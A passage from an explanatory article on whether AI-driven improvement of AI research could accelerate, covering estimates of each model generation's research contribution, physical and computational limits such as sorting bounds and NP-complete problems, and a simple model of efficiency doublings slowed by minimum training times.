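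The 9% is also an average over a period in which AI became much more useful. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last eight of the 16 points, each of those would have added about 19%, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect of each point is probably increasing, noting that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used by internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months, which suggests that it finds them increasingly worth running.

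In a July note for METR (2026), two of the nine called the calculation "very loose" and said they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They would like laboratories to publish more, including their spending on staff, experiments and AI agents, and how much each new model contributes to research.

An acceleration might also be narrow. AI may get better at improving algorithms, where a computer can check the result, without getting equally better at work that is harder to score. Laboratories' software would then improve faster and faster while the rest of the economy changed much less. But a more capable model also earns more money, which pays for more chips, and those make the next model more capable. Cunningham and colleagues think this could lead to acceleration even if the software loop is too weak by itself, although it would be slower because building chips takes time.

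### Limits on speed and limits on the end point

Some objections to runaway self-improvement concern how far it could go, not how fast. Yampolskiy notes that the speed of light and the noise in very small components restrict what any computer can do. He adds that some problems leave no room for improvement. Once a program plays draughts perfectly, more intelligence can't make it play better. No program can solve certain other problems.

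Engineers have almost reached the limit for sorting. Any method that works by comparing numbers needs at least 18.5 million comparisons to guarantee sorting a million of them. Merge sort needs about 20 million at most, so a better method could save less than a tenth. Nobody has a similar figure for training an AI. The training time needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, has fallen by a factor of 700 since then, so the early methods were far from the limit. Today's methods could be close to it or still far away.

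Yampolskiy's list also includes NP-complete problems, such as the six in Levin's 1973 paper. A computer can check an answer to such a problem quickly, but nobody knows a method that always finds one quickly, and most experts believe that no such method exists. If the number of steps doubles with each item added to the problem, a computer twice as fast can handle only one more item in the same time. Yampolskiy infers that we will only ever solve some kinds of problem approximately, and that better solutions to them will come from more hardware, not more intelligence.

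These results concern the worst cases. They would seriously limit the speed of progress if each improvement to an AI required the exact answer to one of those cases, but many of the cases people meet are much easier, and exact answers are often unnecessary. In the worst case, finding the shortest route through 1,000 towns may take longer than the age of the universe, but a delivery company loses little by using a route that is 1% too long. Similarly, AI researchers adopted backpropagation because it trained networks well, without proof that it was the best possible method.

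The height of the limit on software efficiency may have little effect on when software reaches it. At r = 2, with a first doubling of 12 months, software would become 1,000 times as efficient after 39.7 months and a million times as efficient after 40.9. These dates are only about five weeks apart, although the difference in efficiency would matter a great deal for what the AI could do.

A minimum delay has a much larger effect. Suppose each doubling needs a new model that takes at least three months to train. The intervals then shrink from 12 months to three over the first five doublings and stay there. A 1,000-fold gain takes 49 months instead of 40, and a million-fold gain takes 79 months instead of 41. Eth and Davidson point out that laboratories could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training runs instead of making models larger. That would reduce the delay, but each new model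 would improve less on the last.
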